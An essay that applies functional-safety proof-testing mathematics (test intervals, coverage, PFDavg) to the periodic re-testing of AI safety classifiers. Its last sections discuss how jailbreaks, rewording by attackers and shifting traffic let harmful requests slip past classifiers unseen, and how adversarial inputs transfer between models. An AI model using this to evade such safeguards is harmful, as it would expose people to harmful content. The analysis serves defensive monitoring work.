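# Proof-test intervals and proof-test coverage applied to the re-evaluation of safety classifiers

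## What is a proof test, and why do its interval and coverage matter?

A proof test is a periodic check on a protective system that is idle most of the time. Operators of chemical plants, refineries and pipelines run these tests because equipment that rarely has to act can break without anyone noticing until a test or an emergency reveals the fault. The proof-test interval is the time between tests, and the proof-test coverage is the fraction of hidden dangerous failures that a test reveals, weighted by how often each failure occurs. Functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with automatic protection, has rules for setting the interval and methods for estimating the coverage. Companies that run AI systems have a similar-looking problem with safety classifiers, the learned models that screen requests and outputs for harmful content, because a classifier can also get worse without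 anyone noticing.

### A valve that stands open for years

A shutdown valve on the pipe that feeds a pressure vessel normally stays open. If the pressure rises past a set limit, a sensor detects it, a logic unit cuts the current to a solenoid, the solenoid vents the air holding the valve open, and a spring closes the valve. A safety instrumented function is an automatic protective action like this one, carried out by a sensor, a logic unit and a final device. A safety instrumented system (SIS) is the equipment that performs one or more of these functions. A demand is an occasion when the plant needs the protection, and a well-run plant may go years without one.

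In those years the valve can seize. A valve that has rusted open passes the same flow as an open valve that still works, so the people in the control room have no reason to suspect a fault. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance for inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace-safety regulator, is built around this problem. It separates safe failures, which can trip the plant unnecessarily, from dangerous failures, which can stop the protection from working. A safe failure is a nuisance but easy to notice. If the solenoid burns out, for example, the valve shuts, production stops, and somebody goes to look. A dangerous failure that no automatic diagnostic reports is called a dangerous undetected failure. The likelihood that the valve has such a failure grows over time until somebody finds the fault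 and repairs it.

Seizing is only one way for the valve to fail. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* lists four: the solenoid fails to vent, the valve sticks open, the valve closes but not fully (or lets fluid past when closed), and "other unknown failures". HSE gives a failure rate for each but warns that the figures are illustrative and that nobody should use them. Unknown failures have the highest rate, 0.006 a year out of a total of 0.016, which suggests that HSE found it plausible for more than a third of a typical valve's failures to have unidentified causes.

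### What counts as a proof test

Two International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standards govern this work. IEC 61508 applies across industries, and IEC 61511 applies to the process industry. *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users* (Green and Bell, 2017) quotes the 2016 edition of IEC 61511, which defines a proof test as a "periodic test performed to detect dangerous hidden failures in a SIS" so that a repair, where necessary, can return the system to an as-new condition or as close to one as is practical. Repair is as much a part of the definition as detection, since a test that finds a seized valve does not restore the system if the valve stays seized.

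That edition is still in force, and IEC (2026) sells it with a 2017 amendment in its current pack of the series. IEC 61508 is closer to a change, with a third edition expected in early 2027 according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

Many safety devices also check themselves, and the difference between a self-check and a proof test affects the calculation. *Proof Test or Diagnostic Test*, by the consultancy Risknowlogy, sets four conditions for a diagnostic test: it must run automatically, run often (in practice, continuously or nearly so), trigger an automatic response (an alarm is enough), and concern a fault that matters to the safety function. A test that fails any of these conditions is a proof test. A watchdog timer, which catches a processor that has stopped responding, is a typical diagnostic. A check for a dead display on a pressure transmitter helps the maintenance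 team but fails the fourth condition, because the transmitter can still trip the plant without its display.

An automated test can still be a proof test, though people tend to assume that automation makes it a diagnostic. In a partial stroke test, for example, the valve moves a little way towards closing and then back, so that production can carry on. According to Risknowlogy, a monthly partial stroke test is a proof test whether an operator or a computer starts it, because once a month is far too seldom for a diagnostic. HSE also treats the partial stroke as a proof test in its valve example, because the test does not find and correct a failure within the short repair time that the calculation assumes.

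A real demand also reveals failures. If the pressure rises and the valve stays open, the operator learns under real conditions that the valve had seized. Risknowlogy does not count this as detection, because the plant is already suffering the consequence. According to HSE, operators of a system with few demands should find dangerous failures by proof test before a demand reveals them. Demands must therefore be much rarer than tests. Otherwise, operators will first discover many failures in emergencies, and the tests will mostly confirm failures they already know about.

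### From a target to an interval

For safety functions that face few demands, engineers specify how good the protection must be using the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg), which is the probability that the function fails when a demand arrives, averaged over its time in service. They use an average because the probability changes over time. It is close to zero just after a perfect test and repair, rises as the chance of an undiscovered failure builds up, and drops again at the next test, so its graph has a sawtooth shape. A PFDavg of 0.01 means that, on average, the function would fail in one demand out of a hundred.

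The standards sort these probabilities into four bands, the safety integrity levels (SIL), each ten times as demanding as the one below it. Green and Bell reproduce the bands for low-demand operation and the risk reduction factor, which is how many times less frequent the function makes the accident it guards against.

| Safety integrity level | PFDavg | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | above 10, up to 100 |
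| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | above 100, up to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | above 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | above 10,000, up to 100,000 |

HSE, working from the 2001 edition of IEC 61508, defines "low demand" as at most one demand a year and at most two demands per proof-test interval. For functions that must act more often, engineers normally use the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour instead of PFDavg.

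The interval matters because a longer one leaves each failure undiscovered for longer, which raises the PFDavg even though the equipment hasn't changed. Green and Bell give the example of a function whose sensor, logic unit and valve together have 1.6 dangerous undetected failures per million hours, or about one in 71 years. With a perfect test every year, the PFDavg is 0.007, which is in the SIL 2 band. With a test every two years, it is 0.014, and the function reaches only SIL 1. With a test every ten years, it is 0.07.

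IEC 61511 requires operators to calculate the proof-test interval rather than pick a convenient one. Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* (2019) quotes the clause from two editions. The 2003 edition requires the test frequency to be set using the PFDavg calculation. The 2016 edition keeps this rule, adds the per-hour measure for functions with frequent demands, and specifies that the calculation concerns the system "as installed in the operating environment", which rules out a calculation for an idealised plant. A valve in a fluid that leaves deposits will probably seize at a different rate from the same valve in clean dry gas, and may need more frequent tests to meet the same target.

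The hazard analysis determines how much risk reduction the plant needs, which gives the SIL. Engineers then estimate the failure rates and choose an interval short enough to keep the PFDavg under the limit. Risknowlogy cautions against relying too heavily on the result, since the calculation is only as good as its model and data. It advises following the law first, the manufacturer's manual second and the calculation third, and adopting whichever calls for the most frequent tests. If the procedure calls for a test every 12 months but the maintenance team does it every 18, the plant's actual PFDavg will be higher than the calculated one.

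### Why a real test misses things

All of the arithmetic above assumed a perfect test. According to HSE, the calculations that operators rely on typically assume full coverage, meaning that the proof test reveals every undetected dangerous failure mode. HSE has observed that real tests sometimes fall short of this, and it gives five reasons. Some of the examples below are HSE's, and the others come from elsewhere in the engineering literature or are obvious cases.

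1. The test would destroy the component. HSE's example is the canister of powder that suppresses an explosion: firing it would show that it worked, and would also use it up.
2. Nobody can test the component in the usual way while the process is running. Closing a shutdown valve completely stops the flow, so in HSE's valve example the full test has to wait for a plant shutdown that comes every four years.
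3. The test would expose workers to some other hazard, such as high pressure or toxic or flammable material. Opening up a sensor's connection to a line full of toxic gas would be a case of this.
4. Some failure modes do not allow a direct test. Whether a valve can close against the rush of flow from a ruptured pipe is a fair question, but no operator is going to rupture a pipe to answer it.
5. The test method is too weak to reveal every failure mode. Green and Bell mention testers who never check whether a valve closes fully, and testers who never check for blockages in the impulse line (the narrow tube that carries the process pressure to the sensor).

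Some of the listed reasons are physical limits, and others are poor practice. A better procedure would fix most of the problems under the fifth reason. A powder canister, however, can be used only once whatever the procedure, so the operator has to rely on indirect evidence or replace the canister at intervals.

Dangerous failures that a proof test misses stay in the equipment and accumulate until a full overhaul or replacement clears them. Green and Bell give the example of a component with a failure rate of 0.1 per million hours that is tested every year. If each test reveals every dangerous undetected failure, the PFDavg is 0.00044 however long the component stays in service. If each test reveals only half of them, the PFDavg over ten years is 0.0024, more than five times as high, and the component falls from SIL 3 to SIL 2. The test records would be the same in both cases, with ten tests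 done on time. The formula behind these figures splits the failure rate into a part that the test can reveal and a part that it cannot.

In 2006 and 2007, HSE's inspectors found a coverage problem of the fifth type in how offshore operators tested riser emergency shutdown valves, which cut off the pipelines that rise from the seabed to a platform. HSE's *Pipeline Riser emergency shut down valves* (February 2008) reports leak tests at pressures well below the maximum that the pipeline could reach, with little or no attempt to work out what the result implied for the higher pressure.

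More seriously, the same inspections found that when some valves failed their first test, the operators repeated it until the valves passed, then kept using them without reviewing how often to test. Only the first attempt resembles an emergency, because it comes after a long standstill and a real demand allows no second try. Later attempts test a valve that the tester has just loosened. This is presumably why Green and Bell want the record to show the equipment's condition both as the tester found it and as the tester left it, and to state whether the function would have worked if a demand had occurred.

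### The safety classifier

A safety classifier is a learned model that scores items, such as a user's request to a chatbot or the chatbot's reply, with higher scores for items that appear more harmful. The developer chooses a threshold, and the system flags every item that scores at or above it. Depending on the product, the system may then block the item or pass it to a human reviewer. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier fails to flag, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. The operating point is the pair of error rates at the threshold in use.

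Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that 10,000 requests arrive in an hour and 100 of them are harmful. The classifier flags 90 of the harmful requests and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so its miss rate is 10% and its false-positive rate is 1%. The operator could find the false positives by reading all 189 flagged requests. The ten misses, however, are among the 9,811 requests that the classifier did not flag, and nothing in the log distinguishes them from the rest.

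A missed harmful item therefore usually produces no alarm, much as a seized valve produces none. Users may well complain when the classifier blocks a harmless request, but those who wanted something harmful and got it have every reason to keep quiet. If the miss rate in the example tripled to 30%, the operator would see 169 flags in the hour instead of 189, and might attribute the drop to lighter traffic. Some misses surface later, when a victim or a journalist reports the damage, but in those cases a real demand has revealed the failure and the harm is already done. The developer therefore has to test for misses, and faces the same two questions as the valve's operator: how long to wait between tests, and what share of the ways in which the classifier could be failing a test would reveal. Engineers developed proof testing for valves and sensors, and since a learned model does not rust or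 stick, whether their mathematics holds for it is a separate question.

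## How do interval and coverage together set the risk of a hidden failure?

Proof-test calculations for a single device use two short formulas. The simpler one assumes that the test reveals every hidden dangerous failure, and it uses only the failure rate and the test interval. The fuller one also includes the test's coverage and the time until the device is overhauled or replaced. The two results can differ by a whole safety integrity level, and testing more often does little to reduce the difference.

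### One device and a perfect test

Let λ be the device's rate of dangerous undetected failures per hour, and τ the number of hours between tests. If the device works at the start of an interval, the probability that it has failed t hours later is 1 − e^(−λt). While λt is small, this is very nearly λt, so on a graph the probability climbs in a straight line from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next. The average height of such a line is half its final height:

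PFDavg ≈ λτ/2

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), derive PFDavg as an average over time, which is also the fraction of time that the device is out of action. This gives another explanation for the 2 in λτ/2. A failure is about equally likely to occur at any moment between two tests, so on average it occurs halfway through the interval and stays hidden for τ/2 hours. Failures occur at a rate of λ per hour, and multiplying this rate by τ/2 gives the fraction of time without protection. In one of their examples, a PFDavg of 0.0027 corresponds to about 118 hours without protection in five years. This is an average over many devices, most of which would lose no time, while a few would lose months.

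Most tests therefore find no failure. For a device with two dangerous undetected failures per million hours and a yearly test, Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that the average time to the first failure is about 56 years. In a plant with 25 such devices, tests should find a failed one roughly every two years. A long run of clean tests on one device is therefore expected, and is only weak evidence that the estimated failure rate is right.

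The formula holds only when λτ is small and the failure rate is constant. At λτ = 0.01 the approximation is off by less than half a percent, but at λτ = 1 it gives 0.5 when the exact average is 0.37. The constant-rate condition excludes devices that are wearing out. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024) accepts a constant rate as an approximation for the useful life of equipment, but warns that rates for similar components often vary by up to a factor of three either side of the norm. Since PFDavg is proportional to λ, an error of that size in λ puts PFDavg off by the same factor.

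The test also has to be perfect. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Chapter 11. Imperfect Proof-Testing*, take this to mean that the test conditions match those of a real demand, the test reveals every dangerous undetected failure without causing new ones, and repair makes the device as good as new. They call these assumptions unrealistic, but realistic enough in some cases.

Slow repair also raises the risk if the plant keeps running without protection in the meantime. Lundteigen and Rausand account for this by adding λ times the average repair time to the PFDavg. In their example, a safety valve in a subsea well has a failure rate of eight per million hours. The operator tests it every six months, but repairs take a month because they require a hired rig. Hidden failures contribute 0.0175 to the PFDavg, and the wait for repairs adds 0.0058, a third as much.

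### When the test misses some failures

Rausand and Lundteigen deal with incomplete tests by splitting the failure rate in two. If C is the coverage, failures that the test can reveal occur at a rate of Cλ, and failures that it cannot reveal occur at a rate of (1 − C)λ. It helps to imagine two devices in one housing. The tester finds and repairs the faults of one of them every τ hours. The faults of the other stay hidden until a real demand, or until somebody fully renews the equipment, which happens every T hours. Each imaginary device obeys the simple formula with its own rate and its own interval. Because both probabilities are small, the total is close to their sum:

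PFDavg ≈ C·λτ/2 + (1 − C)·λT/2

The test interval τ appears only in the term for revealed failures, so more frequent testing shrinks that term but does not change the term for unrevealed failures.

On a graph, the sawtooth now trends upward. Each test lowers the probability of failure, but only to the probability that a failure the test cannot reveal has already occurred. Because that probability keeps growing, each peak and trough is higher than the last, until a full renewal returns the curve to zero.

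Rausand and Lundteigen plot this curve for a device with λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is one dangerous undetected failure in about 114 years. The yearly test (τ = 8,760 hours) has 80% coverage, and the device is fully renewed every ten years. Putting their values into the formulas gives the first two rows of the table. Each of the other rows changes one thing about the 80% test.

| Regime | From revealed failures | From unrevealed failures | PFDavg | Band |
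|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect yearly test | 0.0044 | 0 | 0.0044 | SIL 2 |
| 80% coverage, yearly test, renewal every 10 years | 0.0035 | 0.0088 | 0.0123 | SIL 1 |
| Same, but monthly tests | 0.0003 | 0.0088 | 0.0091 | SIL 2 |
| Same, but 90% coverage | 0.0039 | 0.0044 | 0.0083 | SIL 2 |
| Same, but renewal every 5 years | 0.0035 | 0.0044 | 0.0079 | SIL 2 |

With a perfect test the device is well within SIL 2, and with 80% coverage it drops to SIL 1. The failures that the test cannot reveal make up a fifth of the failure rate but about 70% of the PFDavg, because each stays hidden for five years on average, compared with six months for the others.

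Monthly testing takes twelve times as much work as annual testing and barely brings the device back into SIL 2. Even continuous testing would leave a PFDavg of 0.0088. An engineer who assumed full coverage would calculate about 0.0004 for monthly tests, which is too low by a factor of 25. Raising coverage to 90% or renewing the device twice as often would each lower the PFDavg more than monthly testing, even with annual tests. With ten tests per renewal, failures that the tests miss account for most of the PFDavg unless coverage is above about 91%.

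The ten-year average also hides a steep rise, from an average of 0.0044 in the first year to 0.020 in the tenth. The first-year figure is the same as with a perfect test because the device started out new. exida's *Why Proof Test Coverage Is So Important for a SIF*, a blog post from a functional safety consultancy, makes the general point that under incomplete testing the PFDavg keeps getting worse until it crosses from one SIL band into another. In this example, the average since the last renewal crosses into another band after a little over seven years.

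Ten years may also be optimistic for full renewal. *PFD Calculation Considering Imperfect Proof Tests* (Gabriel, Hildebrandt and Menck, 2016) gives 15 to 20 years as typical in the process industry and 30 to 40 years, the life of the plant, as the worst case. With renewal every 20 years, the PFDavg in the example rises to 0.021.

A device with high proof-test coverage can still have more undetected failures than one with low coverage. Goble's *How to Calculate Proof Test Coverage* compares two similar devices under the same proof test, counting failures in FIT (failures per billion hours). In the device with weaker self-checks, the proof test reveals 72 FIT and leaves 18 undetected, so its coverage is 80%. In the other device, automatic diagnostics have already caught 70 of those 72 FIT, and the proof test reveals 2 of the remaining 10. Its coverage is 20%, but it has 8 FIT of undetected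 failures, fewer than the first device's 18. The formula uses (1 − C)λ, the rate of failures left over, and C alone is a poor guide to that rate.

### Partial stroke testing

A partial stroke test avoids the cost of stopping the plant for a full test and the risks of shutdown and restart. The test typically moves the valve through 5% to 20% of its travel, according to *An Examination of the Effectiveness of Proof Testing Regimes*, Kriescher's (2025) doctoral thesis on emergency shutdown valves. Movement shows that the valve is not stuck, but not whether it would close completely, close in time, or leak once shut.

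Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 4. Testing and Maintenance*, distinguish a partial test, which is deliberately limited in scope, from an imperfect test, which falls short because of the test conditions or the way people carry it out. The same coverage formula applies to both, with the partial test replacing the regular proof test and the full test replacing the renewal.

In HSE's valve example, which uses illustrative failure rates, there are 0.016 dangerous failures a year. A partial stroke would reveal 0.009 of these, the failed solenoids and stuck valves. With only a full test every four years, the PFDavg is 0.032. Adding partial strokes every three months lowers it to 0.015. Failures that only the full test can reveal account for 0.014 of that, so even hourly partial strokes would not bring the PFDavg below 0.014. The rule that demands must be much rarer than tests applies to the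 least frequent test, so demands in this example should be much rarer than one in four years, however often partial strokes take place.

Rausand and Lundteigen describe two ways an operator can use the gain. The operator can keep the full tests as they are and accept the lower PFDavg as extra safety, or save money by spacing out the full tests until the PFDavg returns to its original value. On HSE's figures, the operator could extend the full-test interval from four years to almost nine and still calculate a PFDavg of 0.032.

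That saving assumes that failure rates stay the same, and they may not. Rausand and Lundteigen warn that a valve that seldom closes all the way may become more likely to fail to close or seal completely. They also list extra wear on parts such as the solenoid, and added complexity that could introduce new dangerous failures, although regular movement keeps the seals from sticking. Kriescher also describes test methods in which somebody fits a collar or jack to limit the valve's travel, so the valve cannot close in an emergency until the test is over. If the tester instead holds a switch by hand, holding it too long can shut down the plant.

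Adding a partial test also lowers the coverage of the full test that follows, as exida's *Why Does My Proof Test Coverage Change with Partial Stroke Testing* explains. If a partial stroke has already revealed a stuck stem, the full test can't find that failure again. Process Industry Informer, a trade publication, gives figures for a valve with 1,981 FIT of dangerous undetected failures. A partial stroke reveals 1,193 FIT, or 60%. A full stroke then reveals another 191 FIT, or 24% of what was left, and a full stroke under operating conditions reveals 401 more. All three tests miss the remaining 196 FIT, about a tenth of the total. Applying the full stroke's stand-alone coverage to the failures left after the partial stroke would count the stuck valves twice.

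For plants that use every kind of test, Gabriel and colleagues set out a three-layer scheme: frequent partial tests, regular proof tests every one to five years, and a rare full renewal. Each layer reveals failures that the more frequent layers miss. Each group of failures contributes its own rate multiplied by half its own interval to the risk of a hidden failure.

### Estimating the coverage

A formula for PFDavg is no help if the coverage in it is unrealistic, and nobody can read the coverage off an instrument. Rausand and Lundteigen estimate it from a list of the ways in which the device can fail. Each failure mode gets a weight, which is its share of all dangerous undetected failures. The engineer multiplies the weight by the chance that the test would reveal that failure mode, adds up the products, and scales the sum by the reliability of the test result, meaning how far the reported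 outcome reflects the true condition of the valve:

C = reliability × sum of (weight × chance of being revealed)

Their sample values for a partial stroke test are as follows.

| Failure mode | Weight | Chance of being revealed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not start to move | 32% | 100% | 32% |
| Starts, but does not reach the end position | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Starts late | 16% | 100% | 16% |
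| Takes too long to close | 24% | 70% | 16.8% |
| Minor leak when closed | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Major leak when closed | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 64.8% |

The reliability factor comes from a checklist of ten weighted questions, such as whether the test has clear success criteria and whether anyone measures how far the valve stem moves. The sample answers give a reliability of 0.89, so the coverage is 0.89 × 64.8%, or about 58%. The scoring looks generous, because a "no" in the sample still earns half credit, so ten "no" answers would give a reliability of 0.5.

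The question about stem movement matters because tests with the same name can measure different things. The trade magazine Chemical Processing reports that an industry working group sorted partial stroke tests into four levels by measurement, analysis and acceptance criteria, starting with a test that uses no instruments. The group also designed a process for determining each level's coverage.

Rausand and Lundteigen took their weights from OREDA, a database of equipment failures on oil and gas installations, and filled the gaps with expert judgement. The chances of revealing each failure are also largely judgement, and modest changes to them alter the coverage. Kriescher found in two sets of field records that about 70% of the valves that failed to close had stuck open. The sample assumes 80%, and substituting 70% lowers the coverage from 58% to 54%. Kriescher also uses a more cautious assumption,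 that a partial stroke has an even chance of revealing either a failure to close or a delayed closure. With the sample's weights, that gives a coverage of 40% before any allowance for the reliability of the result.

Weights can also come from a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA), in which engineers list every way each component of a device can fail and assign each failure a rate from a component database. For example, the spring in a solenoid valve can settle or break. Kriescher puts breakage at 26 FIT, classes it as dangerous because the shutdown valve would then not close, and gives a full stroke test a 100% chance of revealing it. Across all components, a full stroke test without a leak check has a coverage of 82%. The failures it doesn't reveal are all in the valve itself, not in the solenoid or the actuator that turns the valve.

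Published estimates for this kind of test are much less consistent. Kriescher found values from 35% to 90%, and traced some of the lowest to an assumption that the valve must also seal to a specified leakage rate. According to Kriescher, the choice of value can change the PFDavg by almost a factor of ten. The effect is smaller but still serious in the ten-year NTNU example, where the PFDavg is 0.030 at 35% coverage and 0.0083 at 90%. A manufacturer's figure may not be the right one to use, because it often describes a test with a leak check that the plant does not perform.

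Kriescher also tried to measure the weights, using maintenance records for 387 valves over about 54 million hours of operation. The resulting coverage was 81% to 87%, close to the 82% from the FMEDA. A third method, which uses if-then rules to turn expert gradings such as "low" or "high" into numbers, differed from the FMEDA by up to 3% for full strokes and up to 22% for partial strokes. Based on this third method, Kriescher suggests that operators could double the usual intervals for both tests. That seems bold, given how much the two methods disagree about partial strokes.

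The agreement between the field records and the FMEDA is encouraging, but the field estimate assumes that a full stroke reveals every failure to close and every delay, and misses only leaks. Most of the companies that Kriescher approached do not test their valves for leaks, so leaks may be missing from their records. If so, the weight for leaks is too low and the estimated coverage is too high, and more records of the same kind would not correct the error.

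## Does the proof-test model hold for a learned classifier?

Unlike a valve, which may seize between one test and the next, a classifier does not wear out. If nobody changes its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, it will give an item the same score in June as it did in January, apart from small rounding differences between machines. It will therefore pass any fixed test that it passed in January. An engineer could fairly object that repeating the test is a waste of effort and that a formula based on a failure rate does not apply.

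### Random and systematic failures

This objection rests on a distinction functional safety engineers have long drawn between random hardware failures and systematic failures. A random hardware failure happens when a part breaks at an unpredictable time, although the failure rate across many similar parts is fairly stable. A systematic failure is one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or something similar can eliminate it. This definition comes from IEC 61508 and also appears in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in functional safety. Replacing a seized valve with a new one solves the problem, but a programming error is systematic, so a fresh copy of the program has the same fault.

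The λ in the proof-test formulas is a rate of random failures, but IEC 61508 treats all software failures as systematic. Ladkin (2015) points out in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* that the standard therefore sets numerical targets for whole safety functions but not for the software inside them, though he says he does not necessarily support the distinction. Developers instead follow methods the standard recommends for each safety integrity level. According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures. A developer who meets all the requirements may still claim that the function achieves its target.

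Engineers can derive a safety function's allowed dangerous failure rate from its target PFDavg only if they also know the proof-test interval. In *On proof-test intervals for safety functions implemented in software*, Griffiths (2006) argues that the proof-test concept has several problems when applied to software, and that these make it difficult to derive safety integrity levels.

In the formula PFDavg ≈ λτ/2, the allowed rate of dangerous failures, λ, depends on the proof-test interval, τ. For a target PFDavg of 0.01, a yearly test allows 0.02 dangerous failures a year, and a monthly test allows 0.24. If nobody can say what would count as a proof test of the software, the interval is undefined and the allowed failure rate could be almost anything.

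### A probability of failure for software

Researchers who test software statistically have a reply. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, accept that a program always handles the same input in the same way, and they put the randomness in the inputs. Nobody knows which input will arrive next, but each has some relative frequency in use. The program's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that it gets a randomly drawn input wrong:

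pfd = total frequency of all the inputs that the program gets wrong

If the inputs are restricted to harmful items, this is the classifier's miss rate. Ladkin and Littlewood were writing about conventional protection software, so applying their definition to a learned classifier goes beyond what they claim, but the definition does not depend on how the program was made. TR 5469 similarly notes that AI models are often deterministic but seem to behave probabilistically because their environment is so complex.

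A pfd and a PFDavg are both probabilities of failing a demand, but they describe different patterns of failure. A valve with a PFDavg of 0.01 would handle every demand for most of its life, then none once it seized. A program with a pfd of 0.01 fails on the same 1% of its demands throughout its life. More frequent testing lowers the valve's PFDavg but does not by itself change the program's pfd.

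Software can also be out of action, as a valve can. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* gives the example of a program that has already hung, undetected, when a demand arrives. If a classifier service hangs and the product lets items through while it waits, every harmful item gets past. PFDavg describes this kind of failure well, although an automatic check every few seconds would normally catch it and so count as a diagnostic.

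Measuring a pfd requires a suitable sample of test cases. In operational testing, which Littlewood and Wright describe in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, the test cases have the same statistical properties as real use. A program with a true pfd of 0.01 would have about a 5% chance of passing 300 such cases without a failure, so 300 failure-free cases give 95% confidence that the pfd is below 0.01. Ladkin and Littlewood's general rule is that the number of failure-free demands needed is 3 divided by the target pfd for 95% confidence, and 4.6 divided by it for 99%. A target of 0.0001 therefore requires 30,000 failure-free demands for 95% confidence, or 46,000 for 99%.

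Safety classifiers are seldom good enough to pass a failure-free test. One that misses 10% of harmful items will, on average, miss one of the first ten. Its developer has to count the misses and estimate the miss rate. This rate is still a pfd, but the estimate has a margin of error that depends on the sample size.

### When the number no longer applies

Ladkin and Littlewood attach strict conditions to any such number. The output must depend only on the input, each result must be independent of earlier ones, the probability of failure must stay constant, and somebody must detect and record every failure. Future inputs must also have the same distribution as past ones, not just a similar one.

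They illustrate this with software that has a hidden maintenance mode. A particular combination of inputs switches the mode on, and the safety function routinely fails while it is on. The supplier's records contain no examples of that combination, because nobody thought maintenance was relevant to normal use. A customer then installs the software in a plant where the combination occurs now and then. The software keeps failing there, even though the inputs otherwise match those in the supplier's records, which show no failures.

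Something very similar happens with a jailbreak, a way of wording or disguising a request so that it gets past an AI system's safeguards. A jailbreak may be absent from all the traffic the developer has sampled, and once people start using it, the measured miss rate is wrong.

A more gradual change in the mix of requests has the same effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier misses 5% of plainly worded harmful requests and 40% of disguised ones. If 10% of harmful requests are disguised, it misses 8.5% overall. If that share grows to 40%, it misses 19%, even though its weights haven't changed. Rerunning the original test with the same mix of items would still give 8.5%.

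Periodically retesting a frozen classifier is therefore still useful because its inputs change, but a test can reveal such a change only if it includes recent items. Rerunning the old items can reveal only changes to the system itself, such as someone deploying the wrong version.

Ladkin and Littlewood also describe a moderately critical application whose developers had deliberately avoided satellite positioning and assured the assessors that the software did not need it. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. A classifier could likewise have an unknown dependence on an earlier step, such as the program that extracts text from uploaded files. An update to that program could raise the miss rate even if the classifier and the requests stayed the same.

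The two authors seem too strict in requiring inputs to repeat exactly. They consider an operating system with about 100 million failure-free hours on record, and count everything it receives between start-up and shutdown as a single input. Since no such sequence is likely to occur twice, they conclude that the record would be valid only if exactly the same sequences occurred again. Sampling does not normally require this. A random sample of requests can support an estimate of the miss rate for the traffic it came from even if no request is repeated word for word. Their harder question remains, because a sample of last month's traffic cannot show that next month's will be like it.

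A pfd applies to one particular program, so if the developer retrains the classifier or moves its threshold, the old figure does not apply to the new version. The new version may well behave similarly, but that is an assumption until someone tests it.

### Where a classifier differs from a valve

The formulas treat a device as either working or failed. A stuck valve fails every demand, and one attempt to close it shows that it is stuck. A classifier's miss rate can be anywhere between 0% and 100%, and testing a single item cannot reveal a rise from 10% to 15%. The developer also has to decide how large a rise counts as a failure. If the miss rate rises by one percentage point a month for a year, the classifier does not fail at any particular moment, and the number of failures in that year depends entirely on the threshold the developer chooses. Both λ and the coverage also depend on that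 threshold.

The demand rate is a bigger problem for the proof-test model. Proof tests should be far more frequent than demands, but a classifier may face a hundred harmful requests an hour, and no schedule can test it more often than that. If its miss rate rises at noon, some of the extra misses will probably have happened by one o'clock. A timely test of a valve can prevent an accident altogether, whereas testing a classifier can limit how many harmful items get through after a change but can rarely prevent the first ones.

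The per-hour measure that engineers use for functions with frequent demands does not solve the problem, because it still counts transitions from working to failed. Frequent use also tends to expose a broken machine quickly. A driver uses the brakes many times a day and finds out at once if they have failed. A classifier is in constant use too, but its misses leave no trace in the log, so its failures stay hidden like those of a shutdown valve.

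A constant failure rate is also hard to defend, because classifiers tend to get worse in steps, such as when a developer releases an update or somebody publishes a new jailbreak. The developer knows the dates of some of these steps in advance, whereas nobody knows exactly when a valve will seize. The developer therefore does not need to wait for the next monthly test after an update, and can test the classifier before the release and again straight after it.

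The 2 in λτ/2 assumes only that a change is equally likely to happen at any point between two tests, so that it stays hidden for half an interval on average. This is a weaker assumption than a constant rate. It may be roughly true of jailbreaks, whose timing doesn't depend on the developer's calendar, but it is false if changes cluster just after tests. If a team tests on the first of each month and deploys on the second, a deployment mistake goes unnoticed for about 29 days, nearly twice the 15 days the formula suggests.

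Repair also works differently for a classifier. Fitting a new spring to a valve restores the valve to a known condition and leaves its other parts alone. A developer typically repairs a classifier by adding the missed items to the training data and retraining it, which can change its scores on unrelated items and may introduce new misses. Lowering the threshold avoids retraining but makes the classifier flag more harmless items. A plant can fully renew a valve by buying a new one, but a classifier retrained on the same kind of data may well have the same blind spots.

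Perhaps the greatest difference is that some people who make demands on a classifier want it to fail. The pressure in a vessel doesn't depend on whether the relief valve has seized, but someone seeking harmful help from a chatbot can reword a request until it gets through. If a classifier misses 10% of harmful requests and each rewording were an independent attempt, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 65% of the time. Real rewordings are not independent, but a persistent attacker's chance of success will still be higher than 10%.

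Attackers can also share what they find. Suppose that a classifier misses 10% of ordinary harmful requests, and that a new disguise always gets past it. If the disguise spreads until it accounts for 20% of harmful traffic, the overall miss rate rises to 28%. Any pfd depends on the distribution of inputs staying the same, and here the classifier's own weakness has changed it. In a footnote, Ladkin and Littlewood give a similar warning that a malicious insider who knew how to trigger the maintenance mode could disable the safety function almost continually.

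A second classifier may not provide the independent backup that a second valve might. According to TR 5469, inputs that attackers craft to deceive one model generally also work well against models with a different architecture, and combining several models does not always make a system resistant enough to such inputs.

### What carries over

The relation between harm and hidden time does not depend on rust or constant rates. For a classifier whose miss rate has risen, it takes this form:

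extra misses = harmful items per day × rise in miss rate × days until the fix

In the earlier invented case, a classifier receives 100 harmful requests an hour, or 2,400 a day, and its miss rate rises from 10% to 30%. The rise causes 7,200 extra misses if 15 days pass before a test reveals it and the developer corrects it, but only 240 if half a day passes. A shorter test interval helps for the same reason that it helps with a valve, provided that the test can detect the change.

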